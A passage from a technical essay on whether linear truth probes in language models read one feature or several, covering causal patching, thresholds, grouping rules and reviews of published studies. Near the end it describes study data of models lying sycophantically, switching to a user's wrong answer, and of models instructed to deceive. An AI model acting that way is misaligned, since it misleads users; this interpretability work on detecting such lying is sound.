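In the MLP, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that later weights filter out, and patching the whole block made the right answer slightly more likely. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. An optimised direction that has the intended effect is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned, which is also a reason to be cautious about the truth cones.

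Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how a network actually distributes information. Their main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part can also make a direction that everyone considers faithful appear unfaithful. In the small network, the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part of (0, −0.4, 0.8), and patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps only 20% of the effect.

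That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues add that rescaling it to length 1 would make the problem worse, but the calculation gives the opposite result, since the patch then has its full effect. The objection still stands, because the check fails in this network with or without rescaling. Without rescaling, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful direction keeps. With rescaling, both keep 100%. This happens because the output depends on a single weighted sum of the hidden values. In GPT-2's MLP, later layers receive hundreds of different sums, so the check is more informative there.

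Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction captures anything, because patching it changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time. They show how a fractional measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the measured drop is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues argue that a single component rarely decides an answer, and that three components with effects of this size would reverse it. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only force one particular answer, and that directions should be fitted to many examples and tested on separate ones.

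Their dispute is partly about whether a direction must carry information during normal processing to count as part of the model's mechanism. It must when we're comparing truth probes, because we want to know whether the model uses what each probe reads, and we can't learn that from a pathway that exists only during our intervention. So we should also check that ordinary true and false statements differ along the part of the direction that later layers read.

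Most truth probes read the residual stream, where the problem is less likely. Everything the model computes at a token position passes through it, and in GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that leaves all later components unaffected. But their check relied on knowing which three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) were mainly responsible for the model's answer. Without similar knowledge about truth, we can only approximate the check, for instance by using the gradient, the direction in which a small push changes the model's answer most.

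### What each outcome supports

If pushing along a probe's direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, that is only weak evidence about what the probe detects. The push may have been too small, the probe vector may have been the wrong vector to push along, or another part of the model may have compensated. If another direction at the same layer does change the behaviour, and ablating both directions has no more effect than ablating that one alone, we can conclude that the model makes little use of the inactive direction for that behaviour. The probe may still detect truth very well, just as a bedroom thermometer detects the heating without influencing the boiler. If neither of two candidate directions has an effect, that is no reason to treat them as the same feature.

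If two directions have the same effect on the model's behaviour, we can say that either one is enough to change it. To claim that they have the same causal role, we also need their effects to agree across prompts and rephrased questions about as closely as the effects of refits of one direction do, and more closely than those of random directions. Ablations should suggest that the same later computation uses both directions, and the model's activations on ordinary statements should vary along both. Even then, the two probes may give different answers on some inputs.

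If the two directions' effects, compared at equal side effects, differ by more than the effects of refits do, the directions have different causal roles in the tested setting. The probes may still read the same feature, though. Sadeghi and Becker's best probe and mean-difference direction came from the same labelled answers, yet one steered truthfulness much more strongly than the other. A difference in strength alone is therefore poor evidence for two features. The difference is much harder to explain with a single feature if one direction changes what the model accepts as true but not what it says people believe, and the other does the reverse.

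## Reaching a verdict and a count

Two probes can look the same on one test and different on the next, so a count of features needs a fixed order of tests and a rule for combining their results. It is best to settle both before seeing any results, because choosing the measure, threshold and grouping rule afterwards can produce almost any count. To guard against this, Eftekharizadeh assigned each question to a development, selection or test set by a hash of its identity, fixed the decision rules before anyone read the test data, and analysed each test set once. A direction that failed on a test set could not be replaced.

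### The order of the tests

1. **Admit the candidates.** Fix the layer, token position, fitting methods and tolerance, and orient every probe once on the same labelled statements.
2. **Correlate the scores.** Do this for every pair on ordinary statements, separately among true and false ones, so that shared accuracy doesn't inflate the result.
3. **Run the separating inputs.** Use at least one family for each rival meaning, such as popular belief or what the user expects.
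4. **Test for redundancy.** For pairs that still look alike, check whether anything about a statement predicts the difference between the two scores.
5. **Intervene.** Steer and ablate along each direction, if the question includes causal roles.

The first four steps can reuse stored activations, but interventions need new runs of the model for every direction, strength and prompt. Each distinct direction still needs its own intervention test, even within a group of copies, because probes with the same readout can have different causal roles.

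The table gives the verdict each pattern of results supports. Two probes "match" when they agree about as closely as refits of a single probe do.

| Ordinary statements | Separating inputs | Interventions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Not run | Same readout on the inputs tested, causal roles unknown |
| Match | Match | Same effects across prompts and questions, through the same later computation | Same readout and same causal role |
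| Match | Match | Only one direction changes the answers | Same readout, different causal roles |
| Match, or nearly | Clear disagreement | Any | Different readouts |
| Opposite scores | Opposite scores | Any | Same readout with the sign reversed |
| Looser than refits | Same families right and same families wrong, and nothing predicts the difference in scores | Any | Probably one feature, read with different noise |
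| Match | None available | Any | Not distinguished by the data available |
| Refits too variable to compare | Refits too variable to compare | Any | Not distinguished by the data available |

"Not distinguished" is a different verdict from "the same". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method can separate them using that data. Only new kinds of statement can help then. If the probes can't be distinguished because refits vary too much, more statements of the same kind may be enough.

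A failed intervention calls for similar caution. Eftekharizadeh argues that it supports only a verdict of "not established" for the site, strength and measure of behaviour tested, because the model could use the information by another route.

### Setting thresholds

No fixed cosine can separate copies from different features, since orthogonal probes can be copies and nearly parallel ones can detect different features. Correlating the probes' scores avoids that problem but still requires a threshold. Researchers have the same difficulty when they compare features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many features, with only a few active at once. *Llama Scope* (2024) notes that there is no principled threshold for calling two of these features neighbours.

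*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) set a similarity threshold by human judgement. An experimenter looked at pairs of features whose similarity was close to a trial threshold, decided whether their meanings seemed equivalent, and moved the threshold up or down. The search ended at a correlation of about 0.95. That threshold was chosen for those features using that experimenter's idea of equivalence, and there is no reason to expect it to suit truth probes.

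The shuffled-label and refit baselines used earlier for cosines can replace it. A pair counts as copies on this measure if its correlation is within the range of the refits, and as related but different if it falls between the two ranges. If the ranges overlap, a correlation inside the overlap supports no verdict. An example is a correlation of 0.12 when shuffled probes reach 0.15 and refits fall to 0.10.

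Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give exact rules for a shuffled baseline. They compare whole neural networks, and shuffle which inputs correspond, but the arithmetic is the same for probes. From K shuffles and one observed similarity,

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the observed pair) / (K + 1)

To set a threshold at level α, they sort all K + 1 values, including the observed one, and take the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With K = 100 shuffles, p can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.0099.

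*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) illustrates why the baseline has to come from the data at hand. It tested probes that diagnose dementia from brain recordings. A probe for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people had an AUROC of 0.860, which none of 100 shuffles reached. A probe for telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia had an AUROC of 0.670, which nine of the 100 shuffles matched or beat. The shuffled AUROCs had a standard deviation of about 0.11 in both tasks, but only 0.010 on a separate set of epilepsy recordings, where 0.670 would have been far above chance.

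Comparing many pairs requires stricter thresholds here too. If shuffled correlations are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, a single pair has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.08. With twenty probes there are 190 pairs, and if they are independent, the largest correlation has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.17. Gröger and colleagues record the largest similarity in each shuffle and use those maxima as the baseline. The refit threshold also needs to account for the number of pairs. If we call a pair different whenever its similarity falls below the 5th percentile of refits, then among 190 pairs of true copies we should expect to wrongly call nine or ten different.

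Noisier refits also make it easier for two different probes to pass as copies. A team can avoid this by first stating the smallest difference that would matter to it. If a monitoring team cares about disagreement on 1% of texts, but refits disagree with each other on 3%, it can't conclude that two probes are the "same readout" just because they disagree no more than the refits do.

### When similar pairs do not form groups

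Even with good thresholds, verdicts on pairs of probes may not determine how many features there are. In the earlier case of partial overlap, A and C both resembled B but not each other. This can happen because a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of scores, after subtracting each list's average. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If A and C are each 26 degrees from B, they can be up to 52 degrees from each other, which is a correlation of 0.62. In a chain of five probes with correlations of 0.9 between neighbours, the two end probes can be 103 degrees apart, which is a correlation of −0.23.

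A stricter threshold shortens the chains but doesn't remove them. A and C are guaranteed to reach 0.8 only if A's correlation with B and B's correlation with C are both at least 0.95. The count therefore depends on the grouping rule. Here are the counts that five rules give for A, B and C with a threshold of 0.8.

| Rule | When probes share a group | Count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | A chain of similar pairs connects them | 1 | The ends of a long chain may have nothing in common |
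| Complete linkage | Every pair in the group is similar | 2 | B has to go with A or C, and the choice is arbitrary |
| Average linkage | The average similarity between merged groups is high enough | 2 | Extra copies of a probe can change the count |
| Overlapping groups | Every pair is similar, and a probe may belong to several groups | 2 | B belongs to both groups |
| Identical answers | They give the same answer to every input | 3 | Noise splits copies |

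The weakness of average linkage is that the count can depend on how many times the search returned B. With one copy of B, joining A and B leaves C with an average similarity of (0.62 + 0.9)/2 = 0.76 to the group, which is too low for C to join. With five copies of B, the average is (0.62 + 5 × 0.9)/6 = 0.85, so everything merges and the count falls to one.

Grouping probes by identical answers puts each probe in exactly one group, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define sameness on a dataset this way. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, do the same for decision trees, whose questions can be arranged differently and still divide the data identically. Linear probes rarely give identical answers. If two probes for the same feature disagree at random on 1%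 of statements, the chance that they give identical answers to 1,000 statements is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. This rule would count more of these probes as separate features as the dataset grows.

A coarser version works better. For each family of separating inputs, we can record whether a probe ranks true statements above false ones, ranks them below, or does neither, and then group the probes with identical records. Each probe still belongs to exactly one group, and noise on single statements hardly affects the grouping, although the recorded result for a probe close to a cut-off can still go either way.

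Wrongly merging two features is usually the more dangerous mistake, which favours complete linkage, but it is easy to run single linkage as well. If both rules give the same count, the choice between them doesn't matter. If the counts differ, it is more honest to report the range, and worth naming the probes responsible for the gap. *Simbanex* (2024), a tool for exploring research articles by similarity, highlights articles that form bridges between groups, and a report could highlight a probe like B in the same way.

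One can also avoid grouping probes by measuring how many independent directions they span. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) observes that near-duplicate probes barely enlarge this span, so they have little effect on the result. But the span can have fewer dimensions than there are readouts. For example, probes for truth, for popular belief and for the average of the two span only two dimensions, though they give three different sets of scores.

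Someone who only wants a few contrasting probes to inspect can pick them directly. *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data* (2023) describes an algorithm that selects the most different models from a Rashomon set. Its faster variant compares each new model only with the last one added, so it could pick A, then C, then a near-copy of A. Comparing each new probe with every probe already chosen prevents this.

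### An invented example with five probes

The numbers in this example are invented. Each statement's activation has four coordinates. The first, second and fourth are 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The third is 1 if most people believe the statement and −1 if they don't. Each coordinate also has independent noise with standard deviation 0.1.

| Probe | Weights | What it reads |
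|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Truth |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | Truth |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | Popular belief |
| D | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | Truth, with the sign reversed |
| E | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Truth, from a coordinate that later layers ignore |

A team has 5,000 ordinary statements, on which popular belief is right 98% of the time, and 200 statements that most people get wrong. Half the statements in each set are true. Probe C is wrong about 2% of the ordinary statements, and the other probes are wrong about almost none, so all five probes fall within a tolerance of two percentage points once the team flips D's sign. The cosine is −1 between A and D and 0 for every other pair, so the five probes lie along four different lines in activation space.

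The next table gives the correlations between scores before the team reorients D. Each cell gives the value for ordinary statements first, then the value for misconceptions. To keep the numbers simple, each correlation covers true and false statements together.

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / −0.99 | −1 / −1 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| B | | 0.95 / −0.99 | −0.99 / −0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
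| C | | | −0.95 / 0.99 | 0.95 / −0.99 |
| D | | | | −0.99 / −0.99 |

Suppose refits of each probe never fall below 0.98 on either set. A, B and E then match on both sets, and so does D once its sign is flipped. C falls just short of the refits on ordinary statements and is completely reversed on misconceptions. Single and complete linkage both give two readouts, truth (A, B, D and E) and popular belief (C). The team also finds that popular belief doesn't help predict the difference between A's and B's scores, but largely explains the difference between A's and C's scores on misconceptions.

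Several shortcuts would have given a wrong answer. Applying a fixed threshold of 0.9 to ordinary statements and ignoring signs puts all five probes in one group, as does ignoring signs on misconceptions. Using only the misconceptions without first orienting D pairs D with C. Lee, Yao and Finn point out that a classifier and its opposite disagree on every input, yet rely on the same features. We can tell that D is a reversed copy because its relation to A stays the same on both sets, while C's relation to A changes sign.

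For the causal test, the team pushes equally hard along each oriented probe vector and records the change in the log-odds of "yes" to three questions. Pushing along A, B or D adds 2 for "Is this true?", subtracts 2 for "Is this false?" and leaves "Do most people believe this?" unchanged. Pushing along C adds 2 for the question about belief and changes nothing else, and pushing along E has no effect. Treating each set of three changes as a vector gives these cosines:

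| | B | C | D, reoriented | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| B | | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| C | | | 0 | undefined |
| D, reoriented | | | | undefined |

The ablation results are consistent with this. For a true statement, the log-odds of answering "yes" to "Is this true?" start at 4, fall to 2 when the team ablates either A or B, and fall to 0 when it ablates both. Ablating E, alone or in combination, has no effect. In this invented model, later layers add the first two coordinates, so A, B and D share a causal role. The count is two causal roles and one probe with no detected effect, compared with two readouts and four lines.

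The team has to push along the probe vectors here, because it wants to know which coordinates the model uses. If the team first converted A, B and E into representation vectors, using statements where truth and belief are unrelated, all three would be close to (1, 1, 0, 1), so E would seem as influential as A.

Real probes can resemble E. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal components contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's output. Ablating components that contributed only to the probe's score changed the model's output in 25% of cases in one comparison and in none in the other three. Ablating components that contributed only to the output changed the output every time and had almost no effect on the probe's score.

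A probe that predicts a value more accurately can still have less effect when used for steering. In the game from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the probe fitted to both allies and rivals read the secret bit better than the one fitted to allies alone. But in a model instructed to deceive rivals, steering along the ally probe at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93% when the secret bit was 1. Steering along the probe fitted to both moved it only between 37% and 52%.

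### Where to spend labels

In the five-probe example, there are ten pairs, but the team needs labels to answer only one question, whether to trust C or the other four. Labels can't help the team choose among A, B, D and E as readouts, because those four probes give the same answers.

When two true-or-false probes disagree about a statement, exactly one of them is right. If they were equally likely to be right on such statements, the chance that a given probe would match all seven of seven labels would be (1/2)⁷, or 1/128. The chance that one or the other would match all seven would be 1/64. Seven labels can therefore provide good evidence that one probe is better where they disagree.

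To find those seven statements, the team can run both probes on unlabelled statements and label a random seven of the ones where the probes disagree. If the team instead labelled statements at random, finding seven disagreements would take about 7/0.05 = 140 labels for probes that disagree on 5% of statements, and about 350 for A and C, which disagree on only 2% of ordinary statements.

A clean sweep is likely only if one probe is nearly always right. If the better probe is right on 80% of the disagreements, all seven labels favour it just 21% of the time. A bound from Lee, Yao and Finn covers such cases. To pick the best of N classifiers with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

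m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen items, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best classifier and the next best. For two probes and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 8.8. Over all statements, probes that disagree 5% of the time can differ in error rate by at most 0.05, so the bound asks for about 3,500 labels. Among disagreements alone, the gap is 1 if one probe is always right and 0.6 if it is right 80% of the time, and the bound falls to 9 and 25 labels. The bound is cautious, but it shows how much depends on where the labels go. In one of their image experiments, a single label on a strongly disputed item was enough to pick the better of two classifiers, while random labelling worked with 32.

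With more than two candidates, a team can add up the differences between every pair of predictions on each item and label the items with the largest totals. These totals are distorted when several candidates have found the same feature. Suppose there are ten truth probes, one belief probe and one probe that tracks what the user expects. A statement on which the truth probes disagree with the other two has 10 × 2 = 20 disagreeing pairs, while one on which only the belief probe disagrees with the rest has 11. With one probe per feature, both statements would have two. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this distortion by keeping one tree from each group of identical trees, and a team can do the same with probes after grouping them by feature.

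Grouping matters even more for methods that start from the candidates' combined predictions. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, combine these predictions into provisional labels, use them to estimate which model is best, and then request the real labels that should most reduce their uncertainty. Over half the time, they found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 real labels. But copies can distort the provisional labels as they distort a simple vote, which makes the initial estimate worse and leaves more for the real labels to correct.

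Labelling the statements on which two probes disagree can show which probe is better, but it doesn't test that probe where the two agree. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, use labels to decide which of two models is worse on the cases they dispute, and note that this doesn't directly address a bias that both models share. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, warn that models can agree and both be wrong. Suppose two probes disagree on 5% of statements, the better probe is right on all of those, and both are wrong on 4% of the rest. The better probe's error rate is then 3.8%, and labelling the disputed statements would reveal none of these errors.

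Some of the labeled statements should therefore be ones on which the probes agree. If a random sample of 60 such statements contains no shared errors, the rate of shared errors is below 5% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. The sample needs to include the kinds of statement that matter most, such as claims the language model probably gets wrong.

### What to report

A count is hard to interpret unless the report also states the choices behind it, and some of those choices are easy to describe ambiguously. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out, for example, that "three tokens from the end" falls on different kinds of token in different models' chat formats, so a report should describe the position by its role, such as "the last token before the answer". The table lists what to state, with entries for the invented example.

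| What to state | Entry for the five invented probes |
|---|---|
| Model, layer and token position | One model, one layer, the full stop that ends each statement |
| Data | 5,000 ordinary statements and 200 misconceptions, half of each true |
| Admission | Error within two percentage points of the best probe, with D reoriented on ordinary statements |
| Measures | Correlation of scores on each set, and changes in log-odds on three questions |
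| Baselines | Refits of the same probe never below 0.98 |
| Grouping rule | Complete linkage, with the same result under single linkage |
| Count of readouts | Two: A, B, D and E; and C |
| Count of causal roles | Two: A, B and D; and C. No effect found for E at the strength tested |
| Labels | Seven disputed misconceptions, all favouring A over C, and 60 agreed statements without an error |
| Unresolved | Whether A, B, D and E would still agree if the user expected a false answer, since no inputs tested this |

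## Do published truth probes find one feature or several?

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that a direction fitted to one set of simple factual statements often separated true from false statements on other topics and in other sentence forms. Intervening along it also changed the model's answers. Some later researchers describe one truth feature that is clearer in more capable models, while others describe a different one for each kind of task. They used different data and measures, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do.

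### Negation and the case for one direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, tried to explain why probes fitted to affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. They proposed that models use two directions. Along one, true and false statements separate in the same way whatever the wording. Along the other, they separate one way when the statement is affirmative and the opposite way when it is negated. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe that draws on both directions gives the score

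s = at + btp

For affirmative statements, the score is (a + b)t, so fitting a probe to them can't reveal how much of it comes from each direction. The true bit and the prescribed answer were tied together in the same way in the game with allies and rivals. Here, negated statements separate the two directions, because their score is (a − b)t, which ranks them correctly if a is larger and in reverse if b is larger.

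The share of truth-related variance that each direction explains changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% at layer 7 and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. This fits the reversed rankings that the same paper found in layers 4 to 10. The two directions are therefore different, but the polarity-dependent one seems to belong to an early stage of processing.

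Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested eight Llama models to see whether truth classifiers fitted to affirmative statements also work on negated ones. They fitted four kinds of classifier for each of six topics. The classifiers transferred on none of the topics in the two versions of Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. The paper concludes that only capable models have a consistent truth direction.

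They set a low bar for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. They also chose only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12 or 13, which is about where a and b are equal and a probe's score on negated statements tends to cancel out. The two topics that failed might have succeeded a few layers later, so part of the apparent effect of capability could be due to layer depth.

Other results from Bao and colleagues are better evidence of something shared across different kinds of statements and questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted to simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on trivia questions and on exam questions from the benchmark MMLU. On MMLU, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on it. Replacing the model's trained weights with randomly initialised ones lowered the probes' AUROCs from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes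 can't create the signal on their own. But Bao and colleagues accept that the signal may be an overlap between truth and widely held belief, and they did not test whether the model uses it.

Truth probes can transfer from arithmetic to geography. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe fitted to sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about where cities are, and 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. Transfer broke down when the model had to count. A probe fitted to statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on a version with five cities, while a probe fitted to the five-city version reached 0.82. The first probe therefore missed information about the five-city statements that was present in the model's activations. The five-city statements are also longer, which may have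 contributed to the poor transfer.

### Probes for the model's own answers

Much of the evidence for several features comes from a different kind of label: whether an answer the model has just written is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes for this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. Probes that read the activations at the words of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut, had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95 on trivia, mathematics and a test of gender bias.

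Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a simple baseline, the lowest score the model assigned to any token of its answer. They beat it mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, as with different kinds of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

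Failed transfer shows that two probes have different readouts on the target data, but not that the model has two truth features. Each probe could combine the same truth signal with cues that work only on its own dataset. Another result from Orgad and colleagues makes such cues plausible. Probes applied to the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82. They must have detected something like how likely the model was to get the question right. What makes a question hard differs between trivia and mathematics, so a probe that relies on difficulty would transfer badly even if the model had a single truth feature.

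The comparison with the baseline is also weaker than it looks, because combining the probe's score with the baseline might predict better than the baseline alone, even if the two have equal AUROCs. Orgad and colleagues reported the higher of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a reversed ranking looks like a successful transfer in their results.

### Are the task directions orthogonal?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric reason for these failures. They trained logistic regression probes to predict whether three models' answers were correct on seven question-answering datasets. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, but the probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. Across pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer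 was 0.59, so cosine explained about a third of the variation in transfer.

Calling probe directions "orthogonal" because their cosines are below 0.5 overstates how different they are. In the 3,584 dimensions of the main model, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.017, so 0.5 is about 30 standard deviations above chance. The lower cosines among the probe pairs could also be well above chance. Refitting the probes on separate halves of one dataset would show how high the cosines could have been.

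Azizian and colleagues offer further evidence from sparse probes, which give most coordinates a weight of zero. For most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15% of the coordinates in use overlapped. But when several coordinates carry the same signal, a penalty that favours zeros tends to keep one and drop the rest, and which one it keeps depends on small differences in the data. Two sparse probes can therefore read the same feature without sharing any coordinates, like the orthogonal copies with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1).

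They also found that summing the seven probes' weights worked about as well as fitting one probe to all the data. They argue that the directions must be nearly orthogonal, because overlapping directions would have interfered with each other. But adding copies of one vector doesn't cause interference, because the sum points the same way. Suppose seven probes share a component but are otherwise unrelated, and each pair has a cosine of 0.3. Each probe then has a cosine of 0.55 with the shared component, while their sum has a cosine of 0.87, so adding the probes strengthens what they share. The paper's finding is equally compatible with seven unrelated detectors, as long as each adds little to the score on the other tasks.

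Testing a probe on a task left out of training can show whether it found a shared feature or a sum of unrelated detectors, since only a shared feature should carry over to a new task. When Azizian and colleagues fitted a probe to six tasks and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. Even the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes, with weights fitted to the seventh task, did worse than that task's own probe, which is their best evidence for distinct directions. But the task's own probe could have done better by using cues such as difficulty, and six tasks may be too few for a probe to isolate a shared feature. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Junteng Liu and colleagues (2024) trained on more than 40 datasets and found robust transfer to new tasks.

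### Small cosines from small samples

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) controlled for question difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU biology, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For each benchmark, they averaged the differences between right and wrong answers over about 50 questions (fewer for MMLU) to get a direction. Most cosines between the three directions were below 0.17 in absolute value, and none exceeded 0.31. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models have independent subspaces for different notions of a correct answer.

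An average over 50 questions is noisy in thousands of dimensions, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of the noise. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, the length of the average difference is 11.2 times the typical spread of a coordinate, so the squared length is about 125 in units of the squared spread. Sampling noise contributes at least 1/50 of a unit for each of the 4,096 coordinates, or about 82 in total. That leaves at most about 35% of the squared length as signal, so two directions fitted to separate sets of 50 questions would have a cosine of about 0.35 at most. The same calculation gives a maximum cosine for each model.

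| Model | Highest expected cosine between refits on ARC-Challenge | Largest cosine between two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.38 | below 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.62 | below 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B as the model with the strongest separation, but its direction is also the noisiest. Noise on this scale doesn't explain all of the gap between 0.35 and 0.10, but it does mean the cosines should be compared with ceilings like these instead of with 1. The ceiling for MMLU biology is probably lower still, because those calibration sets had only 10 to 30 questions per subject.

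Their transfer results show that a low cosine with a noisy direction means little. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, scoring biology answers along the ARC direction raised accuracy by 20.4 percentage points over the model's own probabilities, while scoring them along the direction fitted to biology didn't raise it at all. The two directions have a cosine below 0.16, but this can't show that biology has its own truth feature, because the biology direction captures almost nothing useful.

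The TruthfulQA results are better evidence for separate features. The ARC direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models, compared with 38 to 45 points for a direction fitted to TruthfulQA. Since popular belief conflicts with the truth on these questions, the ARC direction may partly track how plausible or widely accepted an answer is. Alternatively, right answers on TruthfulQA may have a recognisable cautious style that the TruthfulQA direction relies on. Scoring ARC answers along the TruthfulQA direction would help to decide between these explanations, because a direction that tracks truth should work on ARC too. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the ARC direction lowered accuracy at choosing natural sentence endings by 11 to 27 points, but that task is about plausibility, so the result isn't evidence about how many truth features there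 are.

### "True" and "false" as separate directions

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, raise a different possibility, that truth and falsehood are not two ends of one axis. They tested 16 models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each, on true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They also wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled these "neither". They then fitted one probe to pick out true statements from all the others, and another to pick out false ones.

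The paper argues that the two probe vectors would have a cosine of −1 if truth and falsehood were exact opposites. The actual cosines were less negative. The paper also reports an effective rank, which is 1 for two vectors on one line and 2 for two orthogonal vectors of equal length. It was 1.93 for the paper's best method and 1.73 for a more conventional one.

But the third class alone can produce this result. Suppose activations have one coordinate for truth and another for whether the model recognises the things a statement mentions.

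| Statement | Activation | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| False | (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The weights (1, 1) pick out true statements and (−1, 1) pick out false ones. Their cosine is 0, although truth and falsehood are exact opposites along the first coordinate. If the data contained only true and false statements, "is false" would be "is true" with its sign reversed, and the two probes would be exact opposites. The finding is good evidence that activations also carry something like familiarity, which a probe trained only on true and false statements can fail to separate from truth, but it isn't evidence of two truth features.

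Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested for causal effects. Just before the last words of a statement, they pushed activations both ways along a direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random one. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for their "true" direction, 0.41 for a direction found with Bürger and colleagues' method, and 0.16 for the mean difference. The comparison with random endings rules out the possibility that the push merely made all endings more or less likely. But they steered only along directions for "true", so the experiment can't show whether "true" and "false" have different causal roles.

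### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers a way to reconcile the two sides by proposing that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work for all kinds of statements to ones that work for only one kind. Its main experiments trained logistic regression probes on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the tokens of the model's reply.

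The data cover five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. There are about 1,200 statements of each kind except the ethical one, which has 4,000. The researchers added two kinds of lying:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answered a science question on its own. It then saw the question again with a biography of an expert user who stated an answer. In the dishonest cases the model gave up its original answer for the user's, and in the honest ones the user's answer was the same as the model's original one.
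- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The user asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true reply breaks that request, so it counts as the lie, and a false reply counts as honest.

Probes fitted to any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others, but their AUROCs on both kinds of lying were only about 0.55. A probe fitted to expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. However, a single probe fitted to all the data did about as well on every dataset as the best individual probe.

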